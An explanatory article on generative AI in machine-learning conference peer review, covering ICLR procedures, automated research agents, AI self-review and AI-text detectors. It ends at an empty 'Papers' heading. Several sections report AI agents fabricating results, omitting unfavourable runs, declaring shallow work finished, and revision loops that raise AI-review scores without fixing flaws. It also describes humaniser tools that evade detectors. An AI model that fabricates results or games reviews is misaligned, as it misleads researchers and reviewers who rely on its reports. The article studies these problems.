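# AI-written papers and AI-written reviews at machine-learning conferences

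## How do AI conferences choose papers, and where do AI tools enter?

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish most of their leading work at a few annual conferences. The largest general ones are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). All four choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers volunteer to read the submissions and advise the organisers on which to accept.

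Over the past few years, both authors and reviewers have started using generative AI. Authors draft papers and write programs with large language models (LLMs), systems such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that produce text and code from written instructions. Some authors hand whole experiments to a coding agent, an LLM that writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps with little supervision. Reviewers use LLMs when they judge the papers.

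### Why conferences, and what an acceptance is worth

In most sciences, a conference talk announces work that a journal publishes later. Computer science conferences instead review the full paper, and acceptance counts as final publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, note that researchers often rank these conferences as high as journals or higher. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of computer science conference publishing in the United States, cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who dated the dominance of conferences to the early 1980s.

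In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) attribute the shift from journals to conferences partly to industry, which wanted to see a year's best results in one place, and partly to the value of meeting in person. The other reason is that conferences announce their deadlines in advance, so authors know when they will have an answer. ICLR's authors, for example, submitted by 24 September 2025 for a decision on 22 January 2026. *Beyond Journals* concedes that a process on that timetable cannot replace the long, detailed review of a good journal.

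*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), which argues for reforming the system, describes acceptance at a top conference as the signal that decides hiring, tenure, awards and funding. Some formal rules come close to that description. Tapolcai and colleagues report that the Technion, in Israel, requires doctoral students to have a first-author paper at a top-ranked conference before they can defend a thesis. CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts only papers at top conferences. One advertisement for research scientists on the NeurIPS site asks for a strong publication record at ICML, ICLR, AAAI, NeurIPS or similar venues, though it accepts contributions to open-source research as an alternative. But in Hungary, the subject of *Beyond Journals*, journal articles still count for more.

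The venue also seems to affect how many citations a paper gets. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares papers at general machine-learning conferences with papers from the same year on closely similar topics at language-processing conferences, and finds that the general-conference papers earned about 75% more citations. It attributes the gap to the venue, not merely to who publishes where. But matching papers by content controls for topic much better than for quality, so some of the gap may exist because reviewers at the general conferences picked stronger papers.

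### From submission to decision at ICLR 2026

ICLR is the easiest conference to follow through a full cycle because anyone can read the reviews, the authors' replies and the decisions, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. It runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website for submitting and discussing papers. The 2027 round is still under way, with final decisions due on 16 December 2026, so 2026 is the latest complete example.

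Authors first upload a paper of at most nine pages, plus references and an appendix of any length, which reviewers need not read. Under ICLR's author guide, reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers do not see the authors' names and authors do not see the reviewers'. Reviewers can still learn who wrote a paper, because authors may post a version with their names on it online, and ICLR only recommends that reviewers ignore it.

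The organisers then remove papers that break the rules, whatever their scientific merit. This is called desk rejection, and the grounds for it include naming the authors in the text, exceeding the page limit and failing to supply a reviewer. In 2026 the organisers also desk-rejected papers with hallucinated references, meaning citations to publications that do not exist or that the paper badly misdescribes.

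The duty to supply a reviewer is called reciprocal reviewing. At least one author of each submission had to sign up to review three or more papers, and anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six. A paper was exempt if none of its authors had yet published at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal. ICLR's programme chairs, the researchers who run the selection, reported that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors. These papers add to the work of reviewers supplied by other papers.

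Each paper then goes to an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. Software assigns three reviewers. Under ICLR's 2026 instructions, the area chair adds a fourth by hand and may replace two of the original three. ICLR aims for four reviews per paper and requires at least three good ones. ICML has the same target and minimum.

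Reviewers had about three weeks, from 10 October to 1 November 2025. ICLR asks them to read the whole main text, look up related work, summarise the paper's claims, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend acceptance or rejection with reasons. According to ICLR's chairs, reviewers are judging whether convincing evidence backs the main claims and whether the finding is new and important. The first question is mostly objective, but checking the evidence can take a huge amount of work. The chairs call the second question "entirely subjective".

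Reviewers also score the paper. ICLR's 2026 form had an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, separate scores for qualities such as soundness and presentation, and a rating of the reviewer's confidence. ICML uses 1 to 6 for the overall score and 1 to 5 for confidence. Because each paper has so few reviewers, one reviewer can strongly affect the average. If one of four ICLR reviewers raises a rating by a single step, from 4 to 6, the paper's average rises by half a point, which can be enough to move a borderline paper across the acceptance threshold.

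Authors saw their reviews on 11 November and had until 3 December to reply. They could revise the paper and add new results, and reviewers could change their scores in response. After this period, the area chair discusses the paper privately with the reviewers and writes a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare these recommendations so that no area chair is much more lenient than another, and the hardest cases go to the programme chairs.

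Area chairs do more than average the scores. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* tells them that their judgement "largely determines our program". At ICLR 2024, for example, the lowest average score among accepted papers was 3.6, while at least one rejected paper averaged 8, according to *ICLR 2026 statistics* on Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference scores. Most decisions still followed the scores, with accepted papers averaging 6.4 and rejected ones 4.7.

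ICLR's organisers published the following counts for 2026. The percentages are simple divisions by the number of valid submissions.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 19,525 | 100% |
| Desk-rejected | 779 | 4.0% |
| Withdrawn by the authors | 5,042 | 25.8% |
| Reached a decision | 13,763 | 70.5% |
| Accepted | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| Rejected after review | 8,408 | 43.1% |

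(Desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 59 more than the total. Perhaps some papers count twice. The gap is too small to matter for what follows.)

ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all valid submissions, but the rate is 39% among papers that reached a decision. The difference comes almost entirely from the quarter of submissions that were withdrawn. Authors can withdraw at any time before the decision, including after reading the reviews, and withdrawn papers tend to have the lowest scores. At ICLR 2025, their average score was 4.05, against 4.77 for rejected papers, according to Paper Copilot. A study that leaves out withdrawn papers therefore starts from a stronger pool, and the 39% figure overstates a paper's chances at submission.

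A total of 18,054 people submitted 76,139 reviews, about 4.2 each. That is 5.5 reviews for each of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, more than the four ICLR aims for, but 4.1 for each paper that was not desk-rejected. Reviewers must therefore have spent considerable effort on papers whose authors later withdrew them. A fact sheet from ICLR (2026) lists 21,674 reviewers, about 3,600 more than submitted reviews, and 1,634 area chairs, or roughly a dozen submissions per area chair.

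During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every score to its value before the authors' replies and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to estimate where the discussion would have ended. They found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. Still, the final 2026 scores don't reflect any changes prompted by the authors' replies, and anyone who uses them to study reviewing has to allow for that.

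### Where authors, reviewers and area chairs use AI

People can use LLMs at almost every one of these steps, starting long before submission. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* sets out what authors must disclose, and in doing so lists the ways they use AI. These include proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs, generating synthetic data, implementing methods, interpreting results, drawing figures, drafting sections and formatting references. A coding agent can do several of these in a row. Given a description of a new training method, it can write the program, start the runs, fix crashes and plot the results, while the researcher checks in occasionally.

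Authors can also get an automated review before any human reviewer sees the paper. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, offered authors free AI feedback on their manuscripts for the 2027 conference. After the reviews arrive, an LLM can help write the replies, and an agent can run the extra experiments that reviewers request.

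The best account of how reviewers and area chairs use LLMs is a survey that Kim and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, with 1,486 respondents. Among reviewers who had used an LLM, 73.8% had used it to edit or polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to go through related work. Of the 72 area chairs who described their use, 47.2% had used an LLM to polish their writing and 45.8% to combine the views of several reviewers, which is much of the work of a meta-review. The more questionable uses are probably more common than these self-reports suggest, because the survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught breaking its rules on LLMs, and holders of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented among respondents.

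Those uses differ in how much of the thinking the person hands over. In polishing, a researcher has already decided what to say, and the LLM corrects grammar or smooths sentences. In producing content, the LLM supplies the hypothesis, the code or the interpretation of the results. The most important part of a review is judging which weaknesses are serious, whether the evidence is good enough and what score the paper deserves. ICML's 2026 rules roughly separated this judgement from other uses of LLMs. Reviewers under its permissive policy could use LLMs to understand papers and polish text, but could not ask them for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. Its conservative policy allowed no LLM use.

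In practice the line is hard to draw. Of the 425 survey respondents who reviewed under the permissive policy, 22.8% had an LLM expand their notes or bullet points into full text, which produces a review with the reviewer's opinions in the LLM's wording. Checking a paper's technical correctness was also common, at 40.7%. A reviewer who uses an LLM this way may write every word of the review but get its most important objection from the LLM. ICML's policy did not explicitly cover either case.

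An AI-assisted review is one that a person submitted after using an LLM for any part of the work, from polishing to drafting. A fully AI-generated review takes its text, and usually its judgement, from an LLM. An AI detector, a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a given text, analyses only the wording. It may therefore flag a reviewer who dictated their own notes to an LLM and miss one who took an objection from an LLM and typed it out by hand. Detectors have the same limit with papers, because an author can write all the prose and leave the experiments to an AI agent. ICLR now tries to check the reviewer's judgement directly. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with an LLM to also submit the assessment they wrote themselves beforehand.

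## How are conference papers made with AI tools?

Most authors use AI for only some steps of a paper. The best evidence of what the tools can do alone comes from automated research systems, which pass a project from one LLM agent to the next with little or no human help. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes one of the earliest, The AI Scientist. *FARS* (Tang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a newer one from the company Analemma, which wrote 166 machine-learning papers in a single run. Authors who work with a coding agent use similar models and run into much the same errors, but they can catch those errors between steps.

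### From the question to the references

A person gives The AI Scientist a research area. It proposes ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, then searches a database of papers and drops ideas too close to published work. FARS began with nine broad topics, such as continual learning, but 94 of its 166 papers fell outside them. FARS accepts only ideas it can test without human annotators and within a fixed computing budget, which favours questions that a short benchmark run can answer. At this stage, people mostly contribute a sense of whether anyone would care about the answer. ICLR's programme chairs wrote that current AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions, even when the work is correct. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a physics paper, cites earlier evidence that ideas chosen by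 agents rarely hold up once someone carries them out.

Agents search the literature quickly. FARS stores the text of each paper it finds, a summary of it and a survey of the whole field for its later agents to use. But if an agent misses the closest earlier paper, it will present an old idea as new. Later steps are unlikely to correct the mistake, because the idea was judged original using the same search, though an author who knows the field may notice it at once.

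Authors probably save the most time by using AI to write code, but readers can't see coding mistakes in the finished paper. Tang and colleagues note that current models tend to attempt a long task in one pass and declare it finished after a shallow try. FARS therefore breaks each study into ordered steps and has a second agent check the plan for each one. Even code that runs may not do what the paper describes. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) audited 50 papers from a version of their own system at Google and found that the written method matched the code in only 39. After they added an agent to repair mismatches, all 49 papers in the next audit passed.

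An agent can run experiments for days, launching runs, restarting the ones that crash and collecting results. The author should decide what counts as a fair test, including which datasets to use and which existing methods to compare against. FARS made these choices itself, and 23% of the reviews of its papers described flaws in experimental design, such as confounded comparisons or unfavourable runs left out. Another 7% described results that looked fabricated.

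FARS draws its plots by running scripts over saved results, which is safer than letting a model fill in the numbers. An image model draws the diagrams from a written description, and a person needs to check that they match the method. The AI Scientist sometimes made more basic mistakes with figures, such as printing the same one in the main text and the appendix.

Before FARS writes any prose, one agent links each central claim to the experiment and file that support it. Another agent then drafts the paper section by section and checks the numbers against the logs. Reviewers still reported internal inconsistencies in 13% of reviews, such as different numbers in an abstract and a table. They gave the papers 2.46 out of 4 for presentation but only 2.00 for contribution, so fluent writing did not reliably indicate valuable research. An author has to decide how strongly to state each claim, given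 the evidence.

The AI Scientist adds references by querying the same database for up to 20 rounds and writing a justification for each paper it cites. Models can make up references, but software can catch many of these. In ScientistTwo, 19 of 1,840 references failed a check before the repair step, and none of 1,814 failed afterwards.

AI tools can produce good papers when a person is involved at each step. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. The researchers checked the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a main conference talk. They submitted only one paper, so their success rate is unknown.

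### Authors' self-review with LLMs

An author can give a draft to an LLM along with the conference's review form and ask for scores and weaknesses. The author then revises and asks again until the predicted score is high enough. *APRES* (2026) automates this loop, with one LLM reviewing the paper against a rubric and another rewriting it to raise the score.

Conferences now offer authors a single round of AI feedback before submission. PAT, the Google tool that ICLR offered its 2027 authors, had already given feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline, usually within half an hour. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports 869 survey responses. Of authors with theoretical papers, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix, and 31% of authors whose papers had experiments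 ran new ones because of it. These are the opinions of authors who chose to answer, and they don't show whether reviewers later liked the papers better. But authors can check whether a gap in a proof is real, so the survey is fairly good evidence that self-review with AI catches real mistakes. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* also reports that the tool found calculation and logic errors before submission to STOC 2026, a leading theory conference. Andreas and colleagues warned ICLR authors that PAT can miss real flaws and flag correct statements as errors.

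Repeating the loop of AI review and revision can raise a paper's score without making the paper much better. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM revise human-written ICLR papers that AI reviewers had scored below 6 out of 10. The average score rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points, depending on which model did the reviewing. The researchers then examined 230 complaints that had disappeared from the second set of reviews. Fixing 56 of them would have required things like new baselines or new models, which rewriting could not provide. Human annotators judged that the revision had dealt with 81 of the other 174, so about two thirds of the 230 complaints disappeared without being fixed.

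The rise in review scores after AI revision is partly due to chance. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran ten rounds of review and revision on 984 submissions to language-processing conferences. The same model reviewed and edited the papers, and it could make only cosmetic edits. By the end, 36% of the papers had a higher score and 22% a lower one. When the model reviewed the unedited papers ten times, 27% ended higher and 28% lower. The edits helped, but only by a fifth of a standard deviation. Many of the individual gains were luck, so an author who stops at the first high score is partly selecting a lucky review.

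In ScientistTwo, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores each draft, and if the score is below 8, other agents run extra experiments and revise the paper. Nam and colleagues also scored the drafts with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an online tool that the system had not used during revision.

| Rounds of revision | Average from ScholarPeer, used in the loop | Average from the Stanford reviewer, not used |
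|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The first reviewer's average rose by 2.4 points and the second's by 0.1. The share of papers that the Stanford reviewer would accept did rise from 49% to 73.5% in the first round, but it fell to 69.4% in the second. Hatzel and colleagues connect this kind of pattern to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it.

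Self-review can make a paper clearer and identify missing comparisons for the author to run. It's much worse at catching wrong results, because an LLM that reads only the manuscript can't check the code that produced them. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts examined papers from six automated systems and found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of those that an automated reviewer had accepted. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody should rely on the Stanford reviewer alone.

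### Systems that write the whole paper

The AI Scientist goes through all the steps above and then reviews its own work. Its Automated Reviewer writes five reviews based on the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones for ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. But the Automated Reviewer erred mainly by accepting too many papers, whereas the human reviewers rejected too many. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human figure was 17%. An author who uses such a tool to decide whether a draft is ready will too often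 be told that it is.

Yamada and colleagues also tested the system on human reviewers. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep-learning ideas that had not worked. They had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but edited none of them. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. It was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop was much less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions against 32%, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

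Agents4Science, a conference held later in 2025, was for papers written by AI systems, and AI systems also reviewed them. Nam and colleagues ran four of its accepted papers through their two automated reviewers. One reviewer's scores averaged 3.0 out of 10 and the other's 3.8, and neither would have accepted any of the papers. Because the sample is small and both reviewers are AI systems, this is only weak evidence that the conference's standard was well below that of ICLR or NeurIPS.

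FARS gives a much better picture of typical output, because Tang and colleagues published every paper it completed. The run lasted 417 hours, used a cluster of 160 graphics processors and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Volunteer experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, scoring them on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale. They were told not to penalise short papers or well-tested negative results. The average score was 3.2, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10. Even papers withdrawn from ICLR 2025 scored higher on average, though on a slightly different scale.

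Sixteen of the 140 papers (11.4%) reached an average score of 6, the acceptance threshold, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or more reviews reached it. The reviewers, who could inspect the code and logs, recorded integrity problems in 39 papers. The Stanford reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0, almost two points more than the human reviewers did.

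That gap matters for judging ScientistTwo, whose results look far stronger. It takes a paper already accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, looks for limitations in its method and tries to beat it. It succeeded on 86 of 107 papers, with a median improvement of 7.7% and a mean of 25.2%. The Stanford reviewer rated the resulting papers 5.7 on average, above the accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers in the comparison (5.5) but below the ICML 2026 spotlight papers (6.1), which ICML had singled out among its acceptances. No human reviewers scored ScientistTwo's papers, and the 5.7 average leaves out the 21 problems on which the system failed. People had also already chosen the questions and benchmarks, and agents seem weakest at choosing questions. The code audit is more convincing. Nam and colleagues re-ran the released code to confirm the reported numbers.

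Agents have done worse in tests that leave more of the research to them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. According to a Chinese news report, 科技小蘑菇's *智能的边界* (2026), the agents had six days and about $3,000 of model credit, and used less than half of the credit. The researchers who wrote the two papers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the experiments as poorly motivated and the writing as impenetrable, and one thought the results came from choices made after the fact. There were only two papers, and these reviewers knew they were reading AI output on a problem they had solved themselves, but their complaints are specific and closely match those of the FARS reviewers.

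*Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger test, ran nine agents, all at the frontier in August 2026, on open problems from 15 scientific papers. The agents often stopped before completing a submission, so the researchers let them continue for up to five rounds. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 resulting papers had integrity defects and that none met all the criteria scientists had set.

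*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that AI agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas. In the experiment, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies over twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

### Why many small papers become the cheap strategy

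Writing a paper now takes an author much less time and money. Wheeler (2026), in *Adventures in using AI to write papers*, used spare credit on a $20 monthly subscription to draft several papers he had long wanted to write, on crime analysis and similar topics. Only one took him more than a day. Machine-learning papers usually need more computing, but authors still spend fewer hours on them.

Reviewing a paper takes as much time as it used to, unless the reviewers use AI too. If a paper gets four reviews, as at ICLR 2026, and each takes three hours, every submission takes up 12 hours of other people's time. The three hours are an assumption, and probably low for a paper with long proofs. Now suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an author has 500 hours and can write either one careful paper with a 50% chance of acceptance or 25 quick ones with a 5% chance each. The author then has an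 incentive to write the quick papers, which would get 1.25 acceptances on average instead of 0.5.

| | One careful paper | 25 quick papers |
|---|---|---|
| Author's time | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Expected acceptances | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Reviewers' time | 12 hours | 300 hours |
| Reviewers' time per expected acceptance | 24 hours | 240 hours |

The quick papers are the better choice for the author as long as each has more than a 2% chance of acceptance. In general, they are better when they have a higher chance of acceptance per hour of the author's work, and AI tools raise that ratio by cutting the hours. Reviewing the papers takes other people's time. Reciprocal reviewing requires authors to give some of it back, but ICLR's minimum of six reviews did not rise with further submissions, while 25 papers need about 100 reviews.

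Fully automating a paper is not yet as cheap. At $1,120 per FARS paper, each acceptance would cost about $10,000 if the share of reviewed papers that reached the threshold is treated as the acceptance rate, or $53,000 if only papers with at least two reviews are counted. It is cheaper today for a person to steer an agent and discard its worst output. Few researchers seem to do this on a large scale. ICLR's chairs reported that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, and that many of those authors had acceptance rates well below average. It is probably more common for a researcher to submit a third or fourth paper that would not have been worth writing before. NeurIPS alone received 30,709 main-track submissions in 2026, so even one such paper from a small share of authors can add many submissions.

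In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues call large numbers of submissions that vary slightly on one theme "thinly sliced contributions". They think generative AI has made the problem worse.

During the 2026 round, ICLR reported possible cases in which authors had submitted several slightly different versions of one paper, some perhaps paraphrased by an LLM, without mentioning the others. Paraphrasing needs no new research and makes the copies harder for reviewers to recognise. Extra copies improve the chance of acceptance because reviewing is partly random. In the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, a paper that one committee rejected still had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At ICLR's 27% acceptance rate, a second copy would therefore raise a typical paper's chance of getting in at least once from 27% to about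 38%, if nobody noticed the duplication.

Checking for misconduct is also much slower than committing it. An LLM can invent a reference in a second or so, but ICLR had at least three people look at every 2026 paper that its software flagged for suspicious references. The obvious way for reviewers to reduce their own work is to use the same tools. In Li and colleagues' simulation, an LLM read about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) to generate a paper without running the experiments, but only about 200,000 to review one.

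### The case for the tools

Making papers less work to produce also helps authors who have something worth publishing. Wheeler's drafts came from ideas he had not had time to work on for years. Negative results may benefit most, since writing up a failed experiment takes weeks and earns little credit. FARS writes them up by default, and one of its best-rated papers is a negative result on a proposed fix for how models rank documents. Reviewers praised its clear, falsifiable finding. Researchers can also test more ideas with the same staff before choosing which to publish, although the tools leave that choice to them.

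Authors who are not native English speakers have a particularly strong case for using LLMs. Reviewers score presentation as well as content, and even someone who understands an experiment well may need days to describe it in a second language. An LLM can fix the grammar and make the argument read more smoothly without changing the research. In the ICML survey, 87.3% of respondents said PAT had made their papers clearer, though this figure covers all respondents, not only non-native speakers. For ICLR 2027, PAT's feedback covered the clarity of a paper's English, and any author with an OpenReview account could use it on one paper. Andreas and colleagues said they offered it mainly to make access more equal, since authors who can pay for the strongest models already have this kind of help.

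## How many papers and reviews are written with AI, and how is that measured?

Nobody records how each paper or review was written, so researchers infer AI use from the text or ask people about it. Some use word counts to estimate how much of a large body of text came from LLMs, without identifying which texts. Others use an AI detector to classify each text. Estimates for the ICLR 2026 reviews range from 5% to 66%, mostly because they count different things.

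### Estimating a share from word frequencies

LLMs use some words far more often than researchers do. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) found that several adjectives suddenly became more common in the reviews for ICLR 2024, the conference's first round after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Across thousands of reviews, the size of these increases gives a rough estimate of how much of the text LLMs wrote, though the word "meticulous" in a single review doesn't prove that an LLM wrote it.

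To turn this into a number, Liang and colleagues treat the reviews as a mixture. Let P be the probability distribution of sentences that scientists write and Q the distribution of sentences that an LLM writes. If an LLM wrote a fraction α of the sentences, the whole set follows

(1 − α)P + αQ

and the task is to find α. They estimate P from older reviews that people certainly wrote themselves. For Q, they give an LLM the papers and the conference's reviewing instructions and collect the reviews it produces. A sentence's probability depends only on which adjectives it contains. If p(t) is the share of human sentences containing the adjective t, the probability of a sentence x under P is the product of p(t) for every adjective in x, multiplied by the product of 1 − p(t) for every adjective that is not in x. The calculation for Q is the same, with frequencies from the LLM's sentences. The estimate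 of α is then the value that maximises the log-likelihood of all the sentences x₁, x₂ and so on:

L(α) = Σᵢ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

In other words, it is the mixture that makes the observed adjectives most probable.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2.1% of LLM sentences, and 0.3% of sentences in a new set of reviews. The best estimate of α is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (2.1 − 0.1), or 10%. The real calculation uses all non-technical adjectives at once.

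Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, then applied it to four conferences from 2023 and 2024. They estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. Across the four conferences, the estimates ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%, with the highest at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They found no significant sign of ChatGPT use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who did not respond to authors' replies, which suggests that reviewers may have used ChatGPT when they were short of time.

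An α of 10.6% is a share of sentences, and it doesn't measure how the AI-generated sentences were spread across reviewers. The figure could be about the same if a tenth of reviewers had generated their entire reviews or if every reviewer had generated a tenth of theirs. Another estimate for the same conference is that at least 15.8% of reviews had AI assistance. That is a share of reviews, not sentences, so the two figures don't conflict.

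The method also depends heavily on Q. The estimate will be too low if reviewers use an LLM that overuses different words from the one that supplied the reference text, or if they delete the adjectives typical of LLM text. It could be too high if reviewers who read a lot of LLM text start using words like "meticulous" in their own writing.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the method to individual documents and counted any text with an α above 15% as LLM-assisted. They classified 26.65% of reviews but only 3.31% of papers at ICLR 2025 as LLM-assisted. The share of reviews had almost doubled in a year. Because their reference text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, they may have missed some reviews written with Claude or Gemini. A single review also has few adjectives, which makes its α much noisier than an estimate for a whole conference. The trend is probably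 more reliable than the exact percentage.

### How detectors score a text

Most of the recent figures come from commercial detectors, mainly Pangram and GPTZero. These are classifiers trained on a huge number of human texts and LLM-written counterparts to tell the two apart. According to *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, but a person may still have written some of the sentences in each.

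Free detectors usually measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since LLMs tend to choose predictable words. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested three free detectors and both commercial ones on 50,156 reviews. The best free detector caught only about 70% of the reviews generated entirely by newer models.

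Saha and colleagues took reviews that people had written by 2017, years before ChatGPT, and had LLMs write new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. The detectors labelled each review "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table shows the percentage of reviews that each commercial detector labelled "AI" in the harder half of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

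| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| LLM had the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| LLM also had general advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| LLM expanded a person's main points into a review | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| LLM polished a review that a person had written | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Person wrote the review without an LLM | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A false positive is a text that a detector wrongly flags as AI-generated. On text that people wrote without AI, Pangram produced no false positives in this test and GPTZero produced few. Both companies may have trained their detectors on these old, public reviews, so the real rates could be somewhat higher.

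Polished text is harder to classify because the LLM chose some of the words. It can replace most of a review's wording without changing the opinions, so there is no natural point at which editing becomes writing. The error rate also depends on the LLM. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen.

LLMs sometimes add new criticisms to a review when the reviewer has only asked for better grammar. Saha and colleagues found that this happened more often if the reviewer uploaded the paper, set a generous word limit or did not tell the LLM to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews polished in this careless way as "AI". Saha and colleagues excluded such cases from the table as far as they could.

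Detectors also miss some AI use, so their figures for any AI use are usually lower bounds. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the carefully polished reviews "Human", so a count of reviews with any AI use misses most light polishing. Reviewers can also run AI text through a "humaniser", a tool that paraphrases it to avoid detection. After Saha and colleagues did this to fully AI-generated reviews, Pangram labelled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed". GPTZero still labelled 86.7% "AI", but it gave the same label to 65.6% of humanised reviews that a person had written and an LLM had polished.

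### What a small error rate means for 76,000 reviews

ICLR 2026 had about 76,000 reviews. Suppose a detector catches every AI-generated review and wrongly flags either 0.1% or 1% of the others. How much these false flags matter depends on how many of the reviews are AI-generated.

| | Error rate of 0.1% | Error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags if people wrote every review | 76 | 760 |
| Wrong flags if LLMs wrote 21% of reviews | 60 | 600 |
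| Share of flags that are wrong, if LLMs wrote 21% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of flags that are wrong, if LLMs wrote 1% | 9% | 50% |

Even the 1% false-positive rate is tolerable for estimating a total when AI text is common, since it would turn a true share of 21% into a measured 21.8%. But it would also mean 600 false accusations at one conference. If only 1% of the texts were AI-generated, half of the flags would be wrong, and the measured share would be double the true one. Detectors are therefore much better at showing that AI reviews are common than at proving that a particular reviewer generated a particular review.

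Pangram reports one false positive per 10,000 human texts, or about eight for a conference this size. That rate is an average, and a detector can still give strange results on particular texts. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes a passage of about 300 words from one of his essays that Pangram labelled 100% AI-written with high confidence. He says he has never used an LLM for his published writing. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, Pangram labelled it 100% human. It also cleared the passage when he split it into smaller pieces. This is only one case, but it shows how much the result can depend on which part of a text is submitted.

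### Papers

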